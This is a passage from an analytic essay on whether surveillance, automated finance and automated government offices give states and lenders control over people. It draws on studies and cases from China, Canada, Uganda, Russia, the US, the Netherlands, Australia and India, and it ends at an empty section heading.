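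Technology can make these workers more reliable. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research in which the sociologist Han Zhang and his team analysed 51,611 Chinese government contracts. Some cities make neighbourhood workers carry phones that report their location, and require them to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced such monitoring had significantly fewer protests afterwards. If the monitoring was the cause, a ruler may gain as much from monitoring these workers as from monitoring the public. But the ruler would still need the workers, and tracking a phone does not require advanced AI.

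### Arrests in place of welfare

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that a government that can find its opponents has less reason to please everyone else. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints can spend money on welfare for everybody, so that the second group won't join the first in a protest. Knowing who the committed opponents are lets the dictator arrest them instead, which costs less.

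Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that some places completed earlier than others. Its first stage linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. Counties where this stage was complete by 2005 then spent about 4 to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have.

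The second stage added street cameras, and political arrests nearly doubled in the pilot counties. The average county had only 0.13 such arrests a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, or roughly 63 more arrests a year across all 660 pilot counties. A few dozen arrests could still prevent many protests if the people arrested were organisers.

Welfare spending kept growing in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the police budget alone can't explain it. Pilot counties also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and 4.7% less grain than the comparison predicts. The grain figure calls for some caution, because counties that install street cameras may also be building on farmland. Xu controlled for land area and industrial output, but this may not fully account for the problem. The spending data also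 stop in 2007, only two years after the first stage.

Even so, this is useful evidence that governments spend less on people they no longer fear, a claim Drago and Laine's argument depends on. The surveillance required databases and cameras but very little AI.

The gap in arrests had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had worked. Xu also suggests that people may have learned to hide from the system, which would mean that it was starting to fail. Xu's data don't show which explanation is right.

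### Informers and software compared

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment that compared surveillance by software with an older method of control, the informer. In March 2019, Xu gave paper questionnaires to 539 students at two Chinese universities. They read about a university that had moved students to a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in price. In this scenario, students could join an online complaint to the Ministry of Education, but they risked interrogation and a mark on their record.

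Some of the students then read that the university used informers, others read that it monitored students online, and the rest read that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading.

| Question | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
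| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | no clear effect |
| Willingness to join the complaint (1–4) | 2.3 | no clear effect | −0.28 |
| Share of other students expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Software deterred these students at least as well as informers did, and it did much less harm to their trust in each other and their approval of the university. The reduced harm could matter more than the deterrence, because Tyler finds that people obey authorities they consider legitimate more readily than authorities they merely fear. The Stasi's use of informers gave East Germans good reason to hate it.

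The design favoured digital surveillance in one respect, because the complaint was online. Digital surveillance had almost no effect on whether students would voice their discontent to each other in person. The students were also responding to an imaginary dispute and knew whether the university was watching, which people usually have to guess.

Xu looked for similar effects in China, where online surveillance and censorship increased sharply after explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was already under way. People who answered just after the explosions felt less free to speak or to petition the government than those who had answered just before, but trusted each other as much. The disaster itself could have made people feel less free, although the drop was larger in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

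Xu concludes from this that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance, because people don't sense another person intruding. That seems to depend on how much they think about it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan report two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. Support for surveillance fell significantly when people learned that the state meant to use it for mass monitoring and targeted repression, especially if it involved tracking their phones. *Knowing is disturbing*, which combines another Chinese experiment with 50 interviews, finds that information about digital control made people only slightly more negative but much less positive. The American campaign against plate readers also suggests that people will resist digital surveillance when they know about it and are free to organise.

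A ruler can use surveillance to deter only people who know about it. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes an experiment run in Kazakhstan less than two years after protests in which more than 200 people died. Before answering sensitive political questions, some respondents read a reminder that the government could access their online activity. The reminder discouraged people from expressing their views, mainly those who followed foreign media.

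China's government tries to avoid the problem by presenting surveillance as a way of caring for people. When Guo showed people an official message about cameras helping to look after children and the elderly, their support for surveillance rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

### How long obedience lasts

Surveillance can also lose its effect as people get used to it. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two Chinese surveillance projects that coincided with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant in everyday life, but the effect later faded, and strengthening the surveillance did not sustain it. Chen and Zhan think people got used to the cameras and reassessed the risk of breaking the rules. The effect of the crackdown on drunken driving wore off for much the same reason.

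Suppose cameras catch 60% of the people who break a rule, but the police have time to punish only one in thirty of those caught. The chance of punishment is 2%. People might be careful at first because they assumed that everyone caught on camera would be punished. Once they had seen most offenders go free, they would have little reason to keep obeying, and adding more cameras would not change that.

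AI could help a government here if software can impose penalties as well as detect offences. Fining everyone caught on camera would raise the chance of punishment from 2% to 60%, and the effect might then last. AI would help less with penalties that need officers, such as arrest. Chen and Zhan's results therefore count against the idea that surveillance alone is enough to make people obey, but they don't show what would happen if punishment became as cheap as surveillance.

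### Stopping organisers or changing what people want

A city can have fewer protests even if its people want the same things as before. If the police stop an organiser at the railway station, a thousand people may stay at home because nobody has asked them to protest. The police have controlled the organiser but may never have watched the others. Much of the reduction in unrest in the Chinese studies could have happened this way, since facial recognition and travel databases are well suited to finding particular people.

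Other people stay at home because they expect everyone else to. In Xu's experiment, surveillance seemed to discourage students mainly by lowering the share of others they expected to join, which fell from about 44% to 28% under digital surveillance. Loss of trust seemed to matter little. A student willing to complain if at least a third of the others did would have joined before but would now hold back, despite being just as angry about the dormitory. If half the dormitory joined anyway, that student would have reason to join too. Obedience of this kind can last for years and end in a few days, as it did in East Germany.

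Dahl's measure of power subtracts what people would have done anyway. About 46% of the people in Guo's survey had no interest in taking part in petitions or protests, so a government that counts their obedience as an effect of its cameras overestimates that effect.

Surveillance may eventually change what people want, perhaps because those who never hear criticism stop thinking of it. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the police can stop organisers. Guo's official message changed people's opinions, but it did so through persuasion, without surveillance.

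### What would settle the point

The best test would introduce the same surveillance in different districts in random order and follow them for at least five years. Researchers would record how often people broke the rules, how often they were punished and what they said in anonymous surveys. A dictatorship is unlikely to allow such a study of protests, but a democracy could run one on speeding or fare-dodging. Where a state bans license-plate readers, researchers could run a rougher test by comparing crime on both sides of its border before and after the ban.

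If people kept obeying for years in watched districts where the chance of punishment had not risen, surveillance alone would be enough to make them obey. But if obedience lasted only where punishment had also become more likely, cheaper surveillance would matter mainly to governments that have the means to act on what it finds.

The data in the Chinese studies of unrest and arrests end by about 2020, so researchers need newer data to test the effect of today's language models. They could track how much people write about politics under false names before and after a government publicly unmasks some of them with AI. A lasting drop in this writing, including among people who had never been in trouble, would be strong evidence that cheap identification makes people obey.

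## Whether automation gives lenders and banks more power over people

If AI makes it as easy to punish people as to watch them, it will probably do so first in finance, where software can already refuse a payment by itself. But governments and banks already use laws, lists of names and ordinary software to shut people out of finance. Russia, for example, bars people who ignore a draft summons from taking out loans. AI would have to improve on methods that are already fast and can reach across borders.

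### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022 thousands of people with hundreds of vehicles occupied the centre of Ottawa to protest against Canada's Covid-19 rules, and others blocked border crossings. The government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it ordered banks, insurers and crowdfunding sites to freeze the accounts of anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the gatherings it had banned. The national police, the RCMP, gave financial institutions information about roughly 57 people and organisations, according to Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. The order also covered joint accounts, because the government thought protesters would otherwise use them to get around it.

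The protests then weakened, but how much the freezes contributed is unclear. Police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles between 17 and 21 February. Three blocked crossings in Ontario had reopened before the order took effect. The freezes were also brief, because the government had ended the emergency by 23 February.

The police also warned people unevenly. Denis Beaudoin, the RCMP officer who oversaw the measures, told members of parliament that officers had contacted some people before passing their names to banks. Many replied that they were at the blockades and weren't leaving, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But in an affidavit he said that nobody had contacted the suspects identified by the Ottawa and Ontario police. Those suspects may have heard about the order on the news, but a personal warning is harder to ignore.

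In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed that the government had exceeded its legal powers by declaring the emergency. The court held that freezing an account was not a "seizure" under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, because the relevant section protects privacy and not the use of property. But it found that the government had breached the Charter by making banks give customers' financial records to the police without a warrant. A future government might therefore be able to freeze accounts lawfully in a real emergency if it handled the records differently. The ruling isn't final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal.

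AI could have made the freezes reach much further. The order covered everyone at the banned gatherings, and banks had to check "on a continuing basis" which of their customers were among them. The banks didn't know how to do this, and the RCMP told them to "leverage the news" and look at the internet and social media, which the appeal court called "troubling in the extreme". A model could search those sources for every customer and compare the results with card payments made near the protest. It would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one innocent customer in a thousand at a bank with 10 million customers, about 10,000 innocent people would have their accounts frozen. The order gave such people no procedure for challenging their designation.

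### Sanctions on judges

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and genocide. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigations of American troops in Afghanistan and of Israeli leaders. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who work on such cases. By October 2026 the United States had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors, according to the court, and on 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to respond by activating the Blocking Statute, an EU law meant to protect European companies from foreign sanctions.

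The order freezes any property the judges have in the United States and bars Americans from providing them with goods or services. People who break it risk up to 20 years in prison, and foreign companies that serve a sanctioned person can face sanctions too. Three of the judges, Kimberly Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, sued in June 2026. Their complaint, *Prost v. Trump* (2026), calls the sanctions "tantamount to the financial death penalty".

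Banks automatically block payments to and from sanctioned people, according to Justice Info's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*. They may therefore reject transfers by Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge under US sanctions, even when both banks are European and the payment is in euros. A European bank that had served her for decades closed her account within days. Prost, who is also under sanctions, lost her credit cards, whichever bank had issued them, and a wedding gift she sent by bank transfer went missing for weeks, she said in The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025). Her Amazon voice assistant also stopped answering her. The French judge Nicolas Guillou cannot use most credit cards even in Europe, Euronews (2026) reports.

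Many of these banks don't have to obey the order, but Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that a European bank may still drop a sanctioned customer because it fears for its business in the United States. A threat aimed at American companies therefore changes how foreign companies behave too.

The sanctions seem to have had much less effect on the judges' decisions. The three who sued say they have resisted the pressure, but judges would be expected to say that. Better evidence comes from December 2025, when the United States sanctioned two more judges for voting to reject an Israeli appeal. They had voted that way despite seeing what happened to their colleagues. The law professor Kai Ambos suspects a subtler effect. He raises the possibility that Germany put forward no candidate for the next election of judges because it didn't want to have to defend one against Washington.

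The United States gained far more power over bankers than over judges, by Dahl's measure. A bank loses almost nothing when it drops one customer, but a judge who gave in would lose the independence the job requires. People shut out of finance may still refuse to obey, even if it makes their lives miserable.

AI would add little here, because banks have long been able to match customers' names against a list. It could help find people who aren't on the list but quietly pay a sanctioned person's bills. It could also help some customers. If software could cheaply confirm that a payment broke no rule, a bank could more easily keep a judge as a customer if it wanted to, though it might still fear the US government.

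### A solar panel that the lender can switch off

To enforce a loan, lenders usually need people to find the borrower, take the property and sell it. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024), in *Digital Collateral*, tested a way of avoiding most of this work. They ran an experiment in Uganda with Fenix International, which sells home solar systems on credit. Fenix can switch a system off remotely when a customer stops paying, and on again when payments resume. Customers who have paid for their system can use it to secure another loan, for school fees.

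In May 2019 the researchers texted 27,081 customers with good enough records, and 3,300 said they were interested in a loan (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021, working paper). The researchers randomly assigned the interested customers to three loan groups and a control group that received no offer. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings. Borrowers paid a 50,000 deposit and then owed 3,000 a day, less than a dollar, for 100 days.

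The "secured" group had to accept that Fenix would switch off their electricity if they fell behind. The "unsecured" group received the same offer without this condition. The "surprise" group accepted the condition and then learned that Fenix would not apply it.

After 200 days, 66% of the secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47% of the unsecured ones. This 19-point fall in default is the paper's main result. The lender's rate of return rose by 49 percentage points in the published version, compared with 38 in the working paper.

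The switch could have raised repayment by making borrowers pay when they would otherwise have stopped, or by discouraging people who expected to default from borrowing. The surprise group makes it possible to tell these two effects apart.

| Group | Expected the switch? | Faced the switch? | Share of loan repaid after 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured | No | No | 57% |
| Surprise | Yes | No | about 61% |
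| Secured | Yes | Yes | 70% |

Borrowers in the surprise and secured groups had agreed to the same terms, so they should have been similar people. The 9-point gap between them shows how much the switch changed behaviour. The unsecured and surprise groups both borrowed without the switch, but the surprise group had been willing to accept it, so the gap of about 4 points between them shows the effect of who chose to borrow. Gertler and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the improvement to behaviour and one-third to selection, although the estimate for selection is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

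Only the change in behaviour counts as control in Dahl's sense. It makes up two-thirds of the 19 points, or about 13, so the switch gave the lender a power of roughly 0.13 over whether a borrower repaid in full. That is much less than the professor's 0.98 over Jones's reading, but real borrowers sometimes have no money, and then no threat can make them pay. The effect on behaviour was largest among customers with poor repayment records, who had less to lose if Fenix refused them another loan.

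The result also fits Nagin's view that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Fenix could repossess a system after 180 days without payment, but it did so in fewer than 5% of defaults because many customers lived in remote areas. The switch replaced a severe penalty that borrowers seldom suffered with a mild one they could expect every time. Its effect did not fade over the 200 days, unlike that of the new Chinese surveillance projects.

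### More enforcement and more credit

The loans helped families keep their children in school. In households that received an offer, 91% of children were enrolled, compared with 88% in the control group, and spending on each child's schooling rose by 26%. Enrolment rose whether or not the loan was secured, so the increase did not depend on the electricity switch. The switch made the loans cheaper to offer. Unsecured loans lost so much money that no ordinary lender would have kept offering them.

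The secured loans in the experiment lost money too, because the researchers had asked Fenix to lend larger sums and accept riskier customers. Fenix made a profit on such loans under its normal rules. So a lender could offer them without a subsidy, but would still have to turn some people away.

The median household was charged 92% annual interest for this access, which is not unusual for small loans in Uganda, and had no power for 50 of the first 200 days. Some households chose not to pay on days when they didn't need electricity, so not all of the days without power were punishment. Still, the borrowers had accepted the switch in return for something they wanted, unlike the Canadian protesters and the judges.

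Lenders can already disable borrowers' property remotely without AI. American lenders have fitted more than two million vehicles with devices that can stop them from starting, and lenders in Mexico and India can lock phones. AI could make these switches more precise, for example by learning which evening to cut off a particular family's lights to make them pay soonest. That might not be good for the family or even for lending as a whole. In an economic model by Gertler and colleagues, a stricter lock allows more lending but does more damage when the lender uses it, so a moderate lock can be best overall. A system trained only to maximise repayments could choose a stricter one because its training would not account for that damage.

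### China's list of defaulters

China's social credit system is a collection of separate records and blacklists that different authorities keep. It does not give every citizen a single national score that falls when they misbehave and determines what they can buy, although many people outside China believe it does. One of the most restrictive lists belongs to the courts.

The Supreme People's Court launched this list in 2013 for people who refuse to comply with a court ruling, such as an order to repay a debt. It also includes company representatives. The court publishes their names and part of their identity numbers, and people on the list may not buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods.

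Debtors can evade the list's restrictions. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), a China Daily report, describes a debtor named Gu who took 25 trips abroad despite the ban on buying plane tickets. With his own bank account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him. In 2025, Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for refusing to comply with rulings.

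The court says it added fewer people to the list in 2024, and fewer again in 2025. It takes this as a sign that enforcement and the social credit system are working. That may be true, but the number would also fall if judges became more reluctant to list people or if more debtors settled first. The court's announcement did not include the total number of people on the list, which will keep growing as long as more people are added than leave.

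China's new rules on "credit repair", in force since 1 April 2026, make some bad records easier to remove. According to the law firm CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, the rules sort companies' bad records into three levels. Minor ones stay public for up to three months, general ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. A company can apply to have a record removed once the minimum period has passed and it has corrected the problem. The Credit China website must reply within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. A company that lies in its application gets a new record that stays public for three years.

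These rules cover records of official penalties, and CMS does not say that they apply to the courts' list of defaulters. They illustrate how far the system is from a single score, since a fine and a revoked licence lead to separate records that expire at different times.

AI could close some of the gaps that Gu used. Chinese courts already work with more than ten government agencies to find hidden assets, and in 2025 they set up a single online platform for this. A model that detected unusual spending on a retired couple's cards could have led investigators to him much sooner, but it could also flag families who were only helping a relative buy food. Better tracing would make the list much more effective against debtors who have hidden money, but would make little difference with those who have none.

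### Scores and personal prices

The most obvious use of AI in lending is to predict who will repay. Simple records already help with this. In Uganda, customers with worse-than-average records on their first loan had repaid 15 percentage points less of a later secured loan after 150 days. But the people who accepted the secured loan looked much like those who accepted the unsecured one, both in the company's data and in the researchers' survey. If the selection effect is real, borrowers knew something about their own prospects that neither source recorded. A model that also had data on their phone use and spending might detect it.

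However, better prediction doesn't change what borrowers do. A lender with a perfect model would turn away everyone who was going to default, but the rest would repay as they would have anyway. The switch in Uganda, by contrast, worked mainly by changing borrowers' behaviour.

A score can change behaviour if people know what lowers it. If banks gave lower scores to people who joined protests, and everyone knew this, some people would stay home to protect their chance of a mortgage. Europe's ban on social scoring targets uses like this, which punish people in one part of life for what they do in another. A secret score, like secret surveillance, would deter far fewer people. So a lender that wanted to control people this way would have to reveal at least part of how its score worked, and some applicants would then learn to cheat.

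Better prediction would also let lenders charge each person a different price. Suppose a lender needs to get back 100 on average for every 100 it lends, and recovers nothing from people who default. It must charge a borrower with a 10% chance of default

100 / 0.9 ≈ 111,

and one with a 40% chance

100 / 0.6 ≈ 167.

If a lender serves equal numbers of safer and riskier borrowers and can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about 133. Accurate scores would make credit cheaper for the safer borrowers and more expensive for the riskier ones, who may also be poorer.

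A lender could go further and charge people according to how badly they need the money. A parent whose child is about to lose a school place might agree to repay 200, however low the risk of default. This would work only while no rival offered the same parent a loan with a repayment of 111, so the lender's power would come as much from the lack of alternatives as from the model. The lender would be using prices to control people, rather than just overcharging them, if, for example, it offered the lower price only to parents who let it track their phones.

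The Ugandan experiment can't show the effect of setting a different price for each customer, because Fenix charged everyone the same. Gertler and colleagues think standard prices may also have prevented sales agents from making private deals with customers. If AI set the prices, the agents would have no say in them, and lenders would have one less reason to charge everyone the same.

### What would settle the point

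Researchers could repeat the Ugandan experiment with AI. All the borrowers would agree to the same remote switch, but a fixed rule would control it for half of them and a model would control it for the rest. Because the terms would be identical, any difference in repayment would come from how the lender used the switch. If the model raised full repayment from 66% to, say, 80%, AI would have added about as much control as the switch itself did. If repayment hardly changed, the lender's control would come from the switch, which lenders already have. The researchers should also count the days each household spent without electricity, since a small gain in repayment might come from many more of those days.

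A similar comparison could test the courts' list in China if some courts began using AI to trace hidden assets before others did. Researchers should compare what share of their debts debtors had paid a year after a judgment, and how many people the courts had wrongly restricted. The number of people listed would be a poor measure of success.

Account freezes are harder to test because governments use them in emergencies and combine them with arrests. Banks could at least run their screening models on data from a past protest, without freezing anything, and auditors could check a random sample of the customers flagged. If nearly all of them had been at the protest, a government could extend a freeze from 57 names to thousands with few mistakes. If most had been elsewhere, a government could still use AI to freeze thousands of accounts, but staying away from the protest would no longer keep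 a person's account safe. The threat of a freeze would then give people less reason to stay away.

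## Whether automated government offices gain power over those who depend on them

People who lose a bank account can often open another, but they depend on a single office to issue their passport or pay their unemployment benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to grow if AI takes most jobs. Government offices have been automating decisions about such services for years, mostly without advanced AI. Some gained power over people by doing so, while others ruined people's finances without gaining much control over what they did.

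### Russia's draft register

Russian men aged 18 to 30 must do military service. Draft offices used to call them up with a paper summons, which an official delivered in person and the recipient signed for. If the man was out, an adult relative who lived with him could accept it, according to *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a guide by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Men could therefore avoid the draft fairly easily by keeping out of the official's way, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System*.

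In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that gave electronic summonses the same force as paper ones and created a single register of men liable for military service. The register started in three regions in November 2024 and went nationwide in May 2025. It links records of each man's address, job, education, health, taxes, pension, property and court cases, according to EUAA's *Electronic military register*.

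Suppose a draft office posts a summons on 1 March that tells a man to appear on 15 March. If he ignores it, the law has these effects:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The summons appears in the register, and he may no longer leave Russia |
| 8 March | The summons counts as delivered, even if he has never opened it |
| 15 March | He fails to appear |
| 4 April | He may no longer drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or start a business |

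The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) says the exit ban begins on the seventh day, but Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) and the EUAA say it begins at once. A man therefore loses the right to leave before he has disobeyed anyone, even if the office only wants him to update his details.

None of this requires AI. A change in the law made an unread message count as a delivered summons, and a database lets border guards see the summons.

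### How many men the bans stopped

In December 2025 most of the bans were not being enforced. The lawyer Artem Klyga told Meduza that most people who received a summons could still leave the country, and that nobody had specified how the other bans would take effect. Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* also describes a reader who was notified of restrictions in November but could still take out loans.

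Enforcement became stricter in 2026. In March lawyers saw more cases of border guards stopping men at airports, and more complaints from men who could not get a driving licence or transfer property. Between 18 and 31 August, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted Idite Lesom, a group that helps men avoid service; 50 had got out and 23 had not, according to The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026).

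If all 73 would otherwise have left, the ban changed the outcome for 32% of them. By Dahl's measure, that is a power of 0.32 over whether they left. The true figure could be lower, because men the guards had stopped had more reason to ask for help, or higher, because the group would not have heard from men who never went to the airport.

The system also made mistakes in both directions. One man crossed into Kazakhstan although the register showed he was banned from leaving. Another persuaded his draft office to lift his ban, but border guards stopped him again two days later because they could still see it. A third checked the register before his flight to Yerevan and found no ban. The guards told him he couldn't leave, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later.

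The restrictions are also spreading. In September, The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) reported the first known case of a draft office barring a reservist from leaving Russia. The man was 24 and had already finished his service. According to The Moscow Times' *Нотариусов обязали проверять воинский учет россиян призывного возраста* (2026), a letter of 15 September from Russia's federal chamber of notaries indicated that notaries could refuse to handle mortgages, property sales and business registrations for men aged 18 to 30 without military papers.

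Private companies have begun to help as well. Estate agents now look for overdue summonses before a sale, so that a buyer doesn't pay for a flat the seller can't transfer. But a lawyer from the Russian guild of estate agents told Агентство «Москва», as reported in *Эксперт*, that the authorities had applied the property ban only in some regions and not yet on a mass scale.

The loan and driving bans are weak threats compared with the dangers of military service. Conscripts may have to serve near the Ukrainian border, where drones and missiles strike, and many come under pressure to sign a contract to fight. A man who fears this would probably give up a mortgage to avoid it. The exit ban is more effective because border guards can enforce it against his will. It keeps him within reach of the police, but it doesn't by itself make him report to the draft office.

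Even so, the bans go well beyond what the government could do in 2022, when it called up reservists for the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reports that the maximum penalty for ignoring that summons was a 3,000-ruble fine. The maximum fine is now 30,000 rubles, and Meduza expects the authorities to use the new bans too if they mobilise again.

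### Living people in the record of deaths

The US Social Security Administration keeps a record of deaths so it can stop paying benefits to people who have died. People it lists by mistake can lose their benefits, access to their bank accounts and the ability to work legally. The agency warned in March 2025 that such mistakes could cause hardship and that fixing them was "long and challenging", CBS News reported.

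The next month the Social Security Administration began listing living people as dead on purpose. On 7 April its acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, ordered staff to add immigrants named by the Department of Homeland Security to the record, and to rename it the "Ineligible Master File". His email, which the Social Security Administration (2025) later released, announced the termination of their "financial lives". Homeland Security had just ended these people's permission to stay in the country, and said they were on a terrorist watch list or had criminal records. The government wanted them to "self-deport", according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

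The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) counted 6,231 people whom the agency had listed as dead. Within two weeks, nearly three dozen had gone to Social Security offices, proved that they were alive and got their records restored. The agency stopped listing the rest as dead in early June. From 23 June it marked their records to show that they had no current immigration status, and The New York Times reported that they now appeared as "unverified" in a system banks use to check customers' Social Security numbers. So the correction may not have given them back their bank accounts.

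The inspector general's letter does not include how many of the 6,231 left the country, so it is unclear whether the plan changed what they did. The plan took the government very little work. One official gave the order, and staff added a list of names to a file.

In June 2026 Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security executive, alleged that Homeland Security had sent the agency another 2.7 million names in late April 2025, about 430 times as many as on the earlier list. The Daily Herald reported that he checked a sample and found that everyone in it was alive, including some US citizens, teenagers and pensioners. Agency lawyers warned that marking people on the list as dead could break federal law, and he refused to help. As far as he knew, nobody had marked them as dead when he left in October 2025.

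According to Schofield, an official said that a plan to classify 2.7 million people as dead would ruin their lives. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) have demanded an explanation from that official, while the agency denies that it had such a plan, according to the Miami Herald. If Schofield is right, adding the extra names would have required hardly any extra staff, but the plan still needed the cooperation of someone who understood the computer system.

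### False debts in the Netherlands and Australia

By an early estimate, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and later counts are higher. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims weren't told why the scores were high.

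Officials used the model to help decide whom to investigate, but a much simpler rule caused most of the financial damage. Parents who could not prove that they had paid all of their own share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might owe the full €10,000. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

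From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with their annual tax records, without using machine learning. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the system divided the annual figure by 26.

Suppose someone had no work for 13 fortnights and claimed benefits, then found a job and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The system would average the annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year and count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits. The claimant then had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

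Officials had used averaging before, but they had checked cases by hand. Journalists reported at the time that automation had raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Robodebt gave the government some control in Dahl's sense, since many people paid money they didn't owe. But it gave them no better reason to report their income honestly, because many had already done so and received a debt notice anyway. Being honest would not have protected the Dutch parents either.

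### Food rations in Jharkhand

The government of the Indian state of Jharkhand began to require people to verify their identity with a fingerprint before collecting subsidised food. The system used fingerprint matching and a simple rule that anyone whose print did not match could not collect food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, describes an experiment covering 15 million people that randomised which areas introduced the check first.

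The check was meant to stop shopkeepers from stealing grain and recording it as sold. By itself, it did not reduce theft. It made collecting food slightly more trouble for the average household. For households that had not already linked an identity number to their ration card, it cut the value of the food they received by 10%.

The government later used the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. It sent less to shops that, according to the records, should still have had grain in stock. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that households received. Shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain on the black market could pass the shortage on to customers.

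The officials had therefore gained power over shopkeepers, who did change their behaviour. The households had no such choice because they depended on the office for food. Some went without food because they lacked a linked number or because a shopkeeper had stolen from them in the past.

### When dependence produces obedience

These cases suggest a condition that the argument from dependence leaves out. People have a reason to obey an office only if obeying makes them less likely to lose what they need. Let d be the chance that someone who disobeys loses a benefit, e the chance that someone who obeys loses it anyway, and L the value of the benefit. The gain from obeying is then

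(d − e) × L.

Suppose a benefit is worth 1,000 a month, and an office stops it for 60% of claimants who miss an appointment and 5% of those who attend. Attending is then worth (0.60 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 550 on average. If the office's mistakes raise the 5% to 50%, attending is worth only 100, and a claimant who would lose 150 in travel costs and wages by attending might stay at home.

Greater dependence raises L. For someone with nothing else to live on, L may be so large that even a small difference between d and e is enough to make them attend. But if d and e are equal, the office fails people without gaining any control over whether they attend, however badly they need the money.

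Better AI could widen the gap. A model that read a claimant's letters, medical notes and payslips before the office stopped a payment might prevent many wrongful cuts, and it could detect rule-breaking that had gone unnoticed. That would be fairer to people who follow the rules, but it would also give the office more control. An office that makes fewer mistakes is not necessarily less dangerous, because much depends on what it demands. Accuracy is mostly welcome when the office is checking who missed a medical appointment, but not when it is checking who criticised the government.

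The formula assumes that people know roughly what their chances are. When they don't, frequent mistakes may frighten them into being careful about everything or giving up benefits they are entitled to. A government that wanted to save money might be pleased that people gave up benefits, even if it had never asked for that.

### Welfare as a reason to visit

An office can also use benefits for control without threatening to stop them. The political scientist Jennifer Pan describes this in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), a book about *dibao*, China's main cash benefit for people whose income falls below a local minimum. Pan found that officials also gave it to people they considered a threat to public order, such as former prisoners and persistent petitioners. Some of these recipients were not the poorest applicants.

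The payments gave neighbourhood officials a reason to keep visiting these people, ask about their plans and remind them of what they had to lose. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". In a related experiment, Pan and two colleagues sent requests for help with *dibao* to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third replied, and counties replied considerably more often when the writer mentioned organising a protest.

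This is good evidence that a state can use welfare to control people, but the control came from officials' freedom to bend the rules. A fully automated office that paid everyone below an income limit and nobody above it would remove that freedom. Officials could no longer reward a troublemaker who earned slightly too much, and they would have no excuse to visit. Pan also argues that the practice provoked anger and protest among poor people who saw money go to others they thought less deserving than themselves.

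A government that wanted to keep this form of control could make payments depend partly on a person's police record. It could also have AI agents call every recipient each day, which no government could afford to do with staff. It is unknown whether people would tell an AI agent as much as they tell a neighbour. Guo's finding that neighbourhood workers calm disputes better than cameras do is a reason to doubt it.

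### Who pays for the mistakes

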